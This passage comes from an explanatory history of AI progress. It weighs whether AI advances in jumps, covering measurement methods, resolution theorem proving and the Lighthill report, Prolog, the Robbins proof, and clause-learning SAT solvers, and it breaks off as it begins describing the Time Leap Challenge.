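# Sudden jumps and setbacks in AI progress: new methods from resolution theorem proving to reasoning models, and the record of expert systems

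## What counts as a jump in AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing an illness, recognising a face or translating a letter. Since the 1950s, some researchers have written rules by hand, while others have built programs that learn from examples. Popular histories of the field tend to describe a series of sudden advances, each brought about by a new technique, with disappointing years in between.

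One testable claim is that AI advances mainly when a new method arrives, and that years of refining the old one contribute much less. The rival claim is that progress is steady and only looks abrupt from outside. People on the two sides often use "jump" to mean different things, which makes the disagreement harder to settle.

### Methods, benchmarks, compute and setbacks

A method is a general way of making machines do a class of tasks, such as writing down the rules that human specialists follow, or training neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units whose connections change as the program sees examples. One method can also be a version of another. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmarks in the development of today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers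 in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind most current language models) in 2017, and a few later additions. Every entry after the first is either a kind of neural network or a way of training or using one. A historian can therefore call the transformer either a new method or a refinement of one that was already about sixty years old, so anyone who says that new methods drive progress first has to say how broadly they define a method.

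A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score systems and compare them over time. Without benchmarks, nobody could say how large an advance was. However, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers optimise for the same metrics that people use to assess progress in AI. A rising score may therefore partly reflect how many people decided to work on that test.

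Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. It matters here because developers can raise a score by using a bigger machine, without any new idea.

A setback is a period in which a method stalls, or in which its funding or market shrinks. One can happen without the other, since a technique can keep improving in laboratories after its customers leave. A slump in funding and interest is commonly called an "AI winter", and the usual dates are the mid-1970s and the years after 1987, although not everyone accepts the label.

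### The two claims in print

The broadest statistical case for jumps comes from *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which examined more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including 10,439 algorithms for 385 AI tasks. Yin and Wang identified each attempt that beat the standing record and describe the typical course as "long plateaus punctuated by rare, clustered jumps". The longer a field had gone without a new record, the longer it was likely to continue without one.

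This is strong evidence that advances cluster, but weaker evidence for the claim about new methods. Yin and Wang measure time in attempts, and a thousand failed attempts might take a decade in one field and a month in another. They also count every new record equally, whether it barely beats the old one or doubles it, so their three main findings cover the timing of advances but not their size. The mathematical model they offer as an explanation includes both complete restarts and small refinements, but the refinements produce most of the records.

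*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the case for AI alone, and more boldly. It names four turning points: the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, the revival in 1986 of backpropagation (a procedure for training networks with several layers), the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and the transformer in 2017. According to the paper, each brought a "discontinuous, irreversible" change in the dominant approach. The list mixes different kinds of events. A conference has no performance score, and a change in what most researchers work on differs from a change in what machines can do.

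Dario Amodei takes the other side in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He writes as an insider who heads the AI company Anthropic. He and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the regular improvement of AI systems as developers add compute and training tasks. He makes the sweeping claim that there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase" in what the systems can do, even though the public decides every few months either that AI has hit a wall or that some breakthrough has changed everything.

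*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It calls this approximate continuity. Under this assumption, capabilities may still shoot up within a year if spending or research effort surges. In support, the paper cites work by Owen, who could predict scores on broad collections of tasks to within 20 percentage points when extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. Individual tasks were often much less predictable. Twenty points is a wide margin, and the paper treats a new training technique that lands well above the old trend as unlikely but possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reaches a similar position on algorithms. It calls sudden, large and broad improvements rare but impossible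 to rule out, and adds that the evidence is very limited.

Both claims may be true. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, while the succession of such curves adds up to smooth exponential growth. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, replies that the overall curve may itself be the middle of an S. Alexander's argument about AI is close to Kurzweil's. He argues that past new methods let scaling continue once the old method could no longer turn more compute into better results. If so, a straight line on a chart is poor evidence that new methods are unimportant, because it may take a new one every few years to keep the line straight.

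It is also not obvious that jumps come from new methods. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* credits all four big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which measured individual changes to the way developers train language models, found that a handful accounted for most of the gains in efficiency and that many contributed little. This partly supports the view that progress comes in jumps, though the combined effect of the changes it measured was modest at small scale.

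### Four meanings of the word

A jump most often means a single large gain on some measure. The clearest examples come from technologies other than AI. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. This gain led to little. The ship lost money for years, and apparently no one built a larger one for some forty years.

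A lasting change in the rate of progress differs from a one-off jump. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and for decades the highest such temperature on record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that it rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year after the discovery of a new ceramic superconductor in 1987. There was also a sudden gain, but the new rate mattered more because a one-off gain puts a field ahead by a fixed amount, while a higher rate keeps widening the lead. A higher rate can also begin without a visible jump, and people then notice it only after several more results.

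Steady improvement can also cross a threshold of usefulness. Aeroplanes grew faster in the years after 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. In Grace's interpretation, years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once because planes had previously lacked the range to cross. Similarly, an office may have no use for a computer program that gets one answer in five wrong, but may depend on it once it gets only one in a hundred wrong, even if the error rate fell at an even pace throughout. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that extending a trend line shows how high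 it will be in a given year, but not which height brings about the outcomes people care about.

Finally, public attention and investment can jump. Amodei sets this volatility aside as noise, but *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* counts the record one-day stock-market loss that followed the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign of a true break. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be late or wrong. A history of AI still has to cover attention, because it brings in money and people, and an AI winter is by definition a fall in both.

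### Measuring a jump in years

For gains on a measure there is a fairly simple yardstick. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studied other technologies to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is, and that found ten large and clear-cut jumps among them. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. Take the earlier trend, work out how many years of that trend the new result is worth, and subtract the years that really passed:

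years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) ÷ (earlier gain per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a benchmark score had been rising by 2 points a year and then rose by 12 points in a single year. At the old rate, that gain would have taken six years instead of one, so the result is five years ahead of the trend. If the earlier growth was exponential, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the values.

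AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships and bridges better than AI, where five years is a long time and the imaginary result above would be too small to report. The group also requires at least two earlier data points. It calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that the new result clearly broke with a well-established trend, which the group acknowledges is a matter of opinion.

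The larger difficulty is that the answer depends on choices made before the division, such as whether to track the score or the error rate. If the imaginary score climbs from 60 to 70 per cent over five years and then reaches 82 per cent in the sixth, the error rate falls from 40 to 30 per cent and then to 18 per cent.

| Measure and earlier period | Earlier trend | Gain in the sixth year | Years ahead |
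|---|---|---|---|
| Score, last 5 years | 2 points a year | 12 points | 5 |
| Logarithm of the error rate, last 5 years | errors fall about 5.6% a year | errors fall 40% | about 8 |
| Questions answered per error, last 5 years | 0.17 a year | 2.2 | about 12 |
| Score, last 15 years (starting at 55) | 1 point a year | 12 points | 11 |

The same machine's result can count as a jump under one measure but not under another. The error rate gives the same answer as the score, because each is 100 minus the other. The logarithm of the error rate treats every halving of errors as equal progress, which seems fair when the last few mistakes are the hardest to remove. The inverse of the error rate, which is the number of questions per error, gives late gains even more weight and puts the result above the ten-year threshold. AI Impacts tried all three versions on the 2012 image-recognition result, for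 which it had only two earlier years of data.

The last row shows that the size of a jump depends on how much of the earlier trend is included. If the score had taken ten years to rise from 55 to 60, including those years would halve the average rate and more than double the jump. Real cases can vary just as much. Land speed records contain no jump of ten years or more when measured against one straight line through all the records, but four when AI Impacts breaks the history into several shorter lines. The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the curve. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead if one expects ship size to grow exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date and fits the warships of the period rather well.

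Gaps in the data can make a gradual rise look like a jump. Suppose nobody ran the test between the second year, when the score was 64, and the sixth, when it was 82. At the earlier rate, a gain of 18 points would have taken nine years. It took four, so the jump again equals five years of progress. But the score might have risen by 4.5 points in each of those four years, which would be a faster rate of progress but not a sudden jump. Language models raise the same problem, because developers train them at a few widely spaced sizes. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, showed one of the most dramatic gains known on a set of arithmetic word problems, but the gain appeared across a more than tenfold increase in training compute and may have been gradual within that range.

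The formula also misses recoveries that only return progress to its old trend. If the record doesn't change for six years and then rises by the 12 points the old trend would have added in that time, the formula gives zero. People who lived through those six years would surely call the rise a jump, and a history of setbacks has to account for such cases.

Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on what progress is measured against. Suppose that compute doubled every year during the slow period, that each doubling went with a gain of 2 points, and that in the sixth year the developers used 64 times as much compute as in the fifth. That is six doublings, which correspond to 12 points. The result is five years ahead of the calendar but exactly on trend for compute, so someone who believes in jumps and someone who believes in approximate continuity could both cite it as support.

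The cases that follow are resolution theorem proving, clause learning in satisfiability solvers, expert systems, image recognition in 2012, machine translation and the transformer, the generative AI of 2022, and the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026. They include methods that stalled or lost their market, because successes alone would make it look as though every new method brings a jump.

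## Resolution theorem proving and the Lighthill report

Mathematical proof attracted some of the earliest AI programmers. A proof can take great ingenuity to find, but once written down it can be checked step by step. *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (Davis, 2001) describes two camps that formed in the 1950s. One wrote programs that imitated how people look for proofs, while the other, which included Davis, started from procedures that logicians had worked out on paper. The second camp produced resolution, a rule of inference that J. Alan Robinson published in 1965. Resolution let computers prove theorems that had been far too hard for earlier programs, and AI researchers were enthusiastic. In 1973, the Lighthill report, written for Britain's main funder of university science, listed theorem proving among AI's disappointments.

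### Proving a statement by refuting its opposite

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about all objects of some kind, or about at least one of them. Given suitable axioms, it can express all mathematical reasoning. To prove that a conclusion follows from some axioms, the programs described here added the negation of the conclusion to the axioms and looked for a contradiction. They worked on clauses, which are sets of statements joined by "or", so every axiom was first converted into that form.

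Let a stand for zero, f(x) for the number after x, and P(x) for "x is a natural number". The axioms are that zero is a natural number, and that the number after any natural number is a natural number too. To prove that two is a natural number, the program denies it, which gives three clauses:

1. P(a)
2. not-P(x) or P(f(x))
3. not-P(f(f(a)))

Clause 2 holds for every x, and is simply "if P(x), then P(f(x))" rewritten with "or".

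Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every first-order statement, whether it has a proof. Using a theorem by the French logician Jacques Herbrand, a program can still be guaranteed to find a proof eventually if there is one, although it may run for ever if there isn't. An instance of a clause is the clause with its variables replaced by definite terms such as a or f(a). Herbrand proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, then some finite set of its instances is contradictory too. In the example, clauses 1 and 3 form a contradictory set with just two instances of clause 2, one with a in place of x and one with f(a).

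### Gilmore, Davis and Putnam, and Prawitz

Paul Gilmore's 1960 program generated instances by substituting terms in a fixed order, whether or not they were likely to help, and tested the growing collection for a contradiction. This works immediately on the three clauses above, because a and f(a) are the first two terms in the order. But if f takes two arguments instead of one, the number of terms grows rapidly. Starting from a alone, there are 2 terms after one round of building, then 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 after later rounds. A clause with two variables has an instance for every pair of terms, so by the fifth round it has more than 200 billion instances. This is a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a search must examine grows until no computer can finish the search.

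Gilmore's program also tested its instances slowly. *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory* (Davis and Putnam, 1960) discusses a formula on which the program had run for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without a result. In that time it had made only seven substitutions. To test a set of instances, the program multiplied them out into a list of all the ways they might be true together. Each instance of this formula contained clauses of one, three and four statements, which gives 12 combinations, so seven instances could give 12⁷, or about 36 million.

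Davis and Putnam simplified the clauses directly. If a clause consists of a single statement, that statement must be true, so the program can delete every other clause that contains it and remove its negation from the rest. In the example, P(a) must be true, so the first instance of clause 2 shrinks from "not-P(a) or P(f(a))" to P(f(a)). That in turn shrinks the second instance to P(f(f(a))), which contradicts clause 3. Davis and Putnam used this method to refute Gilmore's formula by hand in under half an hour. The refutation took 25 instances, one for every pair of the first five terms.

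They concluded that slow testing had been the main obstacle, an opinion Davis later called rather naive. The program that George Logemann and Donald Loveland worked on with Davis tested clauses very efficiently but proved nothing of much interest, because it still generated useless instances.

Dag Prawitz had published a remedy in 1960. A contradiction needs a statement and its opposite, so a program can look for pairs that might become opposites and work out which terms would make them opposites. For example, P(a) and not-P(x) become opposites if x is a, so the program has a reason to try a rather than some other term. But Prawitz's procedure still multiplied everything out, as Gilmore's did, and the lists became huge on all but the simplest problems.

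### One rule for everything

Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* combined Prawitz's way of choosing terms with Davis and Putnam's use of clauses. His rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other containing the negation of a statement that can be made to match it. It substitutes terms for variables to make the two statements match, removes the statement and the negation, and joins what is left into a new clause. If nothing is left, the result is the empty clause, which means the original clauses contradict each other.

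Unification is the procedure that finds the substitution. It compares two expressions symbol by symbol until it reaches a difference. If one expression has a variable at that point, and the variable doesn't occur inside the other's term, the procedure replaces the variable with that term throughout and continues. Otherwise it fails. For example, P(x) and P(f(a)) unify when x is replaced with f(a). P(a) and P(f(x)) don't unify, because neither a nor f is a variable. P(x) and P(f(x)) don't unify either, because replacing x with f(x) would produce another x to replace. Robinson proved that whenever two expressions can be made identical, unification finds the most general substitution that does so, meaning one that restricts the variables no more than the match requires.

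Three steps refute the example:

| Step | Clauses combined | Substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | x is a | clause 4: P(f(a)) |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | x is f(a) | clause 5: P(f(f(a))) |
| 3 | 5 and 3 | none needed | the empty clause |

The program has found the two useful instances of clause 2 on the way, without anyone having to list terms in advance.

Logicians traditionally kept their rules of inference simple enough for a person to see at a glance that each step was correct. Robinson pointed out that a computer doesn't need small steps, and he designed a rule, resolution, whose individual steps are often too complicated for a person to take in at once. He also proved that the rule is complete, meaning that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some sequence of resolution steps leads to the empty clause. A programmer therefore needed only one operation, whereas earlier programs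 had alternated between generating instances and testing them.

Much of this had precedents. According to Davis, a 1937 dissertation and his own procedure with Putnam already contained the rule for clauses without variables. Herbrand had used equations like those of unification in his 1930 thesis, and by 1964 Bell Laboratories had a theorem prover that included unification, based on a proposal by Davis. Unlike Robinson's method, that proposal required a separate test for contradictions, and someone had to specify beforehand how many instances of each clause the proof would use. Resolution thus looks like a new method when compared directly with Gilmore's program, but the work from 1960 onward makes it look like the last of several refinements.

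### What resolution could prove

Robinson's paper contains a pair of clauses that a single resolution step refutes. A program that built terms round by round would have needed about 10^64 terms and 10^256 instances before it had the right ones. Robinson devised that pair to show the difference, but he also gave a theorem from algebra. Suppose a system has a multiplication for which (x·y)·z always equals x·(y·z), and the equations x·a = b and a·y = b always have solutions. Then the system has a right identity, an element e such that x·e = x for every x. Resolution proves this in three steps from four clauses. Robinson also reduced Gilmore's formula to two short clauses by six deletions, and one resolution step completed the proof.

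None of this made resolution efficient by itself, as Robinson said. He illustrated this with the first two clauses of the example, leaving out the third. These two clauses are consistent, so there is no contradiction to find, and a program that applies the rule mechanically derives P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))), P(f(f(f(a)))) and so on for ever.

Putting clause 3 back does not fix this. A program that always combines its newest clause with clause 2 will derive P(f(f(a))) at the second step, go on to P(f(f(f(a)))), and never compare either with clause 3. A more systematic program resolves every possible pair in rounds and reaches the empty clause in the second round. But it also resolves clause 2 with itself, which gives "not-P(x) or P(f(f(x)))" and then ever longer versions of the same implication. The first round adds three clauses, and the second adds five besides the empty one. If the program kept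 going, the third would add eight and the fourth sixteen, and the number would double every round after that. When a proof takes many rounds to reach, the program must first work through all the clauses from the earlier rounds. Davis reports that plain resolution could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof.

Some of the waste was easy to remove. Robinson's purity principle deletes a clause if one of its statements has no possible opposite in any other clause, which stops the endless run when clause 3 is missing. His subsumption principle deletes a clause if a more general one makes it unnecessary. The problem of choosing which clauses to combine next remained.

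Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, where Robinson had done part of his work, were already working on that problem before his paper appeared. The bibliography in *Automated Theorem Proving 1965–1970* (Wos and Henschen 1983) dates the Argonne paper on "unit preference" to 1964. This strategy gives priority to clauses with a single statement, because combining one with a longer clause always gives a result shorter than the longer clause. In the example, it postpones resolving clause 2 with itself.

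"Set of support", which followed in 1965, helps much more here. The axioms are presumably consistent, so combining them only with each other cannot produce a contradiction. The strategy therefore requires every step to use the denied conclusion or something derived from it. Starting from clause 3, the program can derive only not-P(f(a)), then not-P(a), and then the empty clause.

Robinson's own remedy of the same year, hyperresolution, combines several resolution steps into one and, in its usual form, keeps only results that contain no negation. This eliminates the ever longer implications but leaves the endless series P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))) and so on, so hyperresolution is the weaker strategy on these clauses. On other problems it can be the stronger one. None of these strategies needs knowledge of the subject the clauses are about.

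Plaisted (2015) recalls in *History and Prospects for First-Order Automated Deduction* that the Argonne program used such strategies to prove that a group is commutative if the square of every element is the identity. This is an ordinary exercise for an algebra student, but Plaisted, who began working in the field in the 1970s, considers the theorems of this period significantly harder than anything earlier programs could manage. In 1966 an interactive prover called SAM contributed to new mathematics. A user guiding it towards a known theorem noticed that an equation it had derived on the way answered a related open question.

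### The case for human methods

Researchers elsewhere in AI were enthusiastic at first. Cordell Green based QA3, a question-answering system, on resolution, and for a while it seemed possible that one general rule might handle any reasoning that could be written in logic. These researchers soon became disenchanted. *The Birth of Prolog* (Bembenek, 2016) describes two lines of research that followed Robinson's paper, one refining resolution and the other rejecting it in favour of programs that reasoned more as people do.

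Woody Bledsoe, a mathematician at the University of Texas at Austin, led one of the main centres of opposition to resolution. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2018), he avoided methods designed for computers despite their power, because he thought people should be able to read and understand what a machine had done. His alternative, "natural deduction", was closer to human reasoning. Plaisted credits him with showing that resolution could not easily solve some reasonably simple problems in set theory. For anyone who cared only about results, this was a more damaging objection than unreadable proofs.

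Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took another approach. Carl Hewitt's programming language PLANNER stored knowledge as procedures, and a program called whichever procedure matched the current situation. The rule "if P(x), then P(f(x))" might become an instruction to try proving P(x) whenever the program needed P(f(x)). This let programmers specify how to use a fact, which a list of clauses does not. But the search problem remained in another form. When a procedure failed, the program simply went back and tried another, and a version of PLANNER used at MIT made it hard to take account of why the first had failed.

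### Lighthill's argument and the replies

The Science Research Council, which funded most scientific research at British universities, had been receiving more and more applications for work on AI. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. He spent two months on his survey and wrote it in 1972. The Council published it with several replies the following year, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

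Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a middle category that he called "building robots". He supported the first two and criticized the third most harshly. Theorem proving fell under advanced automation, so resolution was not his main target, but he used it to support a more general argument in which he singled out combinatorial explosion as a cause of disappointment throughout the field.

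Lighthill argued that the number of ways to combine facts grows explosively as the store of facts grows, and that faster computers hardly help. If a search has ten options at every step, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further ahead. He said that those most involved in theorem proving now acknowledged this. He thought that programs did work when programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, but that most of the intelligence then came from the programmers, and the long-hoped-for general problem solver was as remote as ever.

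Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and were studying heuristics, rules of thumb for cutting down a search, because of it. He saw no reason why a heuristic should count for less because a person had supplied it. He dismissed Lighthill's doubts about large stores of knowledge as almost an act of faith, since nobody yet knew how far good heuristics would go. John McCarthy of Stanford University made the same point about the explosion, but his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for theorem proving. He also named PLANNER, MIT's alternative, among the general schemes whose inventors had made predictions that did not come true.

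Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He thought the real question was whether any principles for using heuristics apply across many subjects. He could name one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about searching for the shortest path, and he doubted there were many more.

The two sides accepted the same facts about resolution but drew different conclusions. Sutherland and McCarthy correctly said that the combinatorial explosion was already well known, but neither could point to a general method that had overcome it. Lighthill defined heuristics as stored human knowledge about a type of problem. Set of support does not fit that definition, since it works equally well for groups, numbers or geometry. Lighthill therefore had good evidence that the general methods of 1972 were too weak, but much less for his conclusion that highly general systems should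 not be expected before the end of the century.

An overview later published with the Lighthill papers says that the report caused "a massive loss of confidence in AI" in the British academic establishment, including the funding body, and that this lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme did not come until September 1982, with a review meeting on what the British called intelligent knowledge-based systems. Its findings became part of the government-backed Alvey Programme. The overview gives no sums, so the size of the cut is hard to judge. The report was also not necessarily responsible for all of the lost growth. Even Sutherland, who defended the field, thought Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of a large sum such as £1 million straight away. Whether the 1970s amounted to an AI winter is a wider dispute that also involves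 the United States.

### Prolog and the Robbins proof

While the British were arguing, Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel in France were turning resolution into a programming language, Prolog. They wanted a program that could draw conclusions from texts in French. Bembenek dates the first version of Prolog to 1972 and the definitive one to 1973, the year the Lighthill report came out.

A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules and then asks a question. In the running example, clause 1 is a fact, clause 2 is a rule for proving P(f(x)) by proving P(x), and the denial in clause 3 is the question. To prove P(f(f(a))), the program tries to prove P(f(a)), then P(a), which it finds among the facts. These are the same three resolution steps that set of support produced.

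Prolog avoids much of the explosion by giving up some generality. Each rule may have only one conclusion, and the programmer influences the search by ordering the rules. Robert Kowalski expressed the principle in 1979 as "algorithm = logic + control", where the logic states what is true and the control determines how the computer uses it. Prolog never completely separated the two. It is still the most popular logic programming language, but logic programming has remained a niche. Modern satisfiability solvers also still use a form of resolution to learn from failed searches.

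General theorem provers took longer to recover. According to Plaisted, for some years after the first wave they were not much more powerful than the early Argonne programs. Better strategies and more efficient ways of storing clauses improved later provers. The Argonne group had also added a rule called paramodulation, which lets a program replace one side of an equation with the other inside a larger expression. William McCune rewrote Argonne's slow prover from scratch in the programming language C, and the result, Otter, was much faster.

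McCune then wrote EQP, a program for problems made up of equations. In 1996 it proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem about Boolean algebras, the systems that obey the laws of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had proposed that three equations were enough to define them. Two say that the order and grouping of additions don't matter, and the third, in which n(x) is the complement of x, is:

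n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Earlier work had shown that it would be enough to derive one more equation:

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

The logician Alfred Tarski had studied the problem without finding a proof. According to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, EQP ran for eight days, used 30 megabytes of memory and found a fifteen-line proof, which nobody noticed until a day later because the job was running in the background. Mathematicians could check the proof by hand. *The New York Times* reported it on the front page on 10 December 1996.

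Lighthill had expected progress in mathematics to come from observing in more detail how mathematicians prove theorems. EQP owed little to such observation. It searched an enormous number of equations using rules that Argonne had developed for machines, which is closer to what Robinson had in mind. Still, resolution's early supporters had hoped for more than one famous success in thirty years. A few years after EQP's success, Beeson put the number of theorems first proved by computer at fewer than 100.

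The size of the 1965 jump, if it was one, depends on what is counted. Plaisted mentions an early Argonne paper that credited resolution with cutting the explosion in Davis and Putnam's method by a factor of more than 10^50. He adds that faster testing and a different order of generating terms might reduce the figure, which measures instances avoided on selected problems. Judged by the theorems computers could prove, the advance was from very simple logical formulas to student exercises. AI Impacts' formula can't settle the question because there is no series of earlier results on a single measure. The nearest thing to a shared test was Gilmore's formula, but the results for the three methods are in different units: 21 minutes of computing without an answer, half an hour of work by hand, and seven operations on paper.

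Robinson's rule best fits the first sense of a jump, a single large gain, if the gain is measured by the work needed to find useful instances. There is little sign of a lasting change in the rate of progress, since provers improved slowly in the following years. Attention also jumped, but it fell away within a decade. The Robbins proof is a case of steady improvement crossing a threshold, since an open problem is either solved or unsolved.

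## Clause learning in satisfiability solvers

Plain resolution spends most of its time deriving clauses that are not needed for a proof. In the mid-1990s, two groups of researchers wrote programs that searched by trial and error and used resolution to derive a new clause only when a trial failed. This made solvers thousands of times faster on some industrial problems, though few people outside the field noticed.

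### The problem and the 1962 procedure

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, starts from a list of clauses about variables that can each be true or false. A program called a SAT solver must either find values that make every clause true or show that there are none. Unlike first-order logic, SAT has only finitely many cases to check, but 100 variables allow more than 10^30 combinations. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for every SAT problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

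Many practical questions can be written as SAT problems. To test a chip, for example, engineers need an input that makes a faulty circuit give a different output from a correct one. The variables stand for the signals on the wires, and the clauses describe the gates.

Until the late 1990s, most solvers that could prove a problem unsolvable followed a procedure that Davis, Logemann and Loveland published in 1962. The solver picks a variable, guesses its value and works out the consequences with Davis and Putnam's rule for clauses with only one statement left. If some clause can no longer be true, which is called a conflict, the solver returns to the most recent guess for which it has tried only one value, undoes everything after it, and tries the other value. If no such guess is left, the clauses contradict each other.

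### Learning from a conflict

Consider three clauses:

1. not-x1 or x2
2. not-x1 or x3
3. not-x2 or not-x3

If the solver guesses that x1 is true, clause 1 makes x2 true and clause 2 makes x3 true, which leaves clause 3 false. A clause-learning solver then works backwards through the clauses it used. Resolving clause 3 with clause 2 removes x3 and gives "not-x1 or not-x2". Resolving this result with clause 1 removes x2 and gives "not-x1". The solver adds this learned clause to its list.

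So far it has gained nothing, because the 1962 procedure would have switched x1 to false anyway. The advantage shows in a larger problem. Suppose there are two more clauses:

4. x1 or y or x4
5. x1 or y or not-x4

Suppose also that the solver first guessed that y is false, then guessed the values of ten variables unrelated to these five clauses, and only then tried setting x1 to true. After the first conflict it sets x1 to false, and clauses 4 and 5 then require x4 to be both true and false. Resolving these two clauses gives "x1 or y", and resolving that with the learned clause "not-x1" gives "y". The solver can therefore jump back past the ten irrelevant guesses and set y to true. The older procedure would change the tenth irrelevant guess and reach the same two conflicts again. It might go through all 1,024 combinations of the ten values before it reconsidered y.

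Marques-Silva and Malik credit this method, called conflict-driven clause learning, to two mid-1990s solvers, GRASP and relsat. Like resolution, it had precedents. In *GRASP* (1996), Marques-Silva and Sakallah acknowledge that AI researchers had long studied how to jump back past irrelevant choices and record combinations that fail. The GRASP solver tied these ideas closely to the step that works out the consequences of each guess, so it could trace a conflict through every value that a guess had forced.

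Clause learning also has drawbacks. Analysing conflicts takes time, and the list of learned clauses can grow exponentially if the solver keeps them all. In their experiments, Marques-Silva and Sakallah therefore had GRASP soon delete learned clauses of more than 20 statements.

GRASP's developers compared it with two other solvers, POSIT and TEGUS, allowing 10,000 seconds per problem. The largest difference came on a class of 149 problems about circuit faults. GRASP solved all of them in a total of 126 seconds. POSIT solved 64 and TEGUS 53, and each used about 11 days of computing time, mostly on problems it never finished. GRASP was therefore more than 7,500 times as fast on this class, and the true factor must be higher because the time limit stopped the other two before they had solved every problem.

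GRASP was slower on other classes of problems. On one set of ten, POSIT needed 72 seconds and GRASP almost three hours. Clause learning did best on problems like the circuit faults, where each clause involves few variables and a conflict tends to have a compact cause. Marques-Silva and Malik likewise describe the gains as large for structured problems, unlike randomly generated ones.

### Chaff and the value of engineering

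The next big improvement came from a better implementation of the same method. *Chaff* (Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, 2001) describes a solver whose conflict analysis closely resembles GRASP's. Solvers typically spent more than 90 per cent of their time working out the consequences of guesses, so Moskewicz and colleagues tried to speed up that step.

A clause forces a value only when all but one of its statements are false. Chaff detects this by watching just two statements in each clause, neither of them false. The more obvious method is to keep a count for every clause and update it each time one of its statements becomes false. As long as neither watched statement becomes false, the clause can't force a value, and the solver can ignore it. If one becomes false, the solver looks for a replacement, and if it can't find one, the other watched statement has to be true. When the solver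 backtracks, it doesn't need to change which statements it watches.

Chaff also chose its next guess with a rule that needed little computation. Each statement had a counter that went up whenever the statement appeared in a newly learned clause, and the solver picked the unassigned statement with the highest count. From time to time it divided all the counters by a constant, so recent conflicts mattered most. Moskewicz and colleagues report that this rule alone made Chaff about ten times as fast on the hardest problems.

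On an older collection of test problems, Chaff performed about as well as its rivals. On problems from the verification of microprocessors, it did far better. It finished one set of 100 in 3,143 seconds, while GRASP and another solver, SATO, each failed to solve 19 of the first 20 within 1,000 seconds per problem. Moskewicz and colleagues claim a speed-up of ten to a hundred times on difficult problems, and they attribute it to more efficient engineering of a five-year-old method rather than to cleverer learning.

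*Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) lists applications of these solvers in hardware and software checking, planning and bioinformatics. In most of these, the solver is a component of another tool, which may be why the public paid little attention. Recognition came from specialists, and the Design Automation Conference lists an award for the Chaff paper from two professional societies in electronic design.

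### The Time Leap Challenge

Computers also became much faster in these years, which might explain much of the progress. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested this by comparing new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. "Team SW" ran solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor, while "Team HW" ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer.

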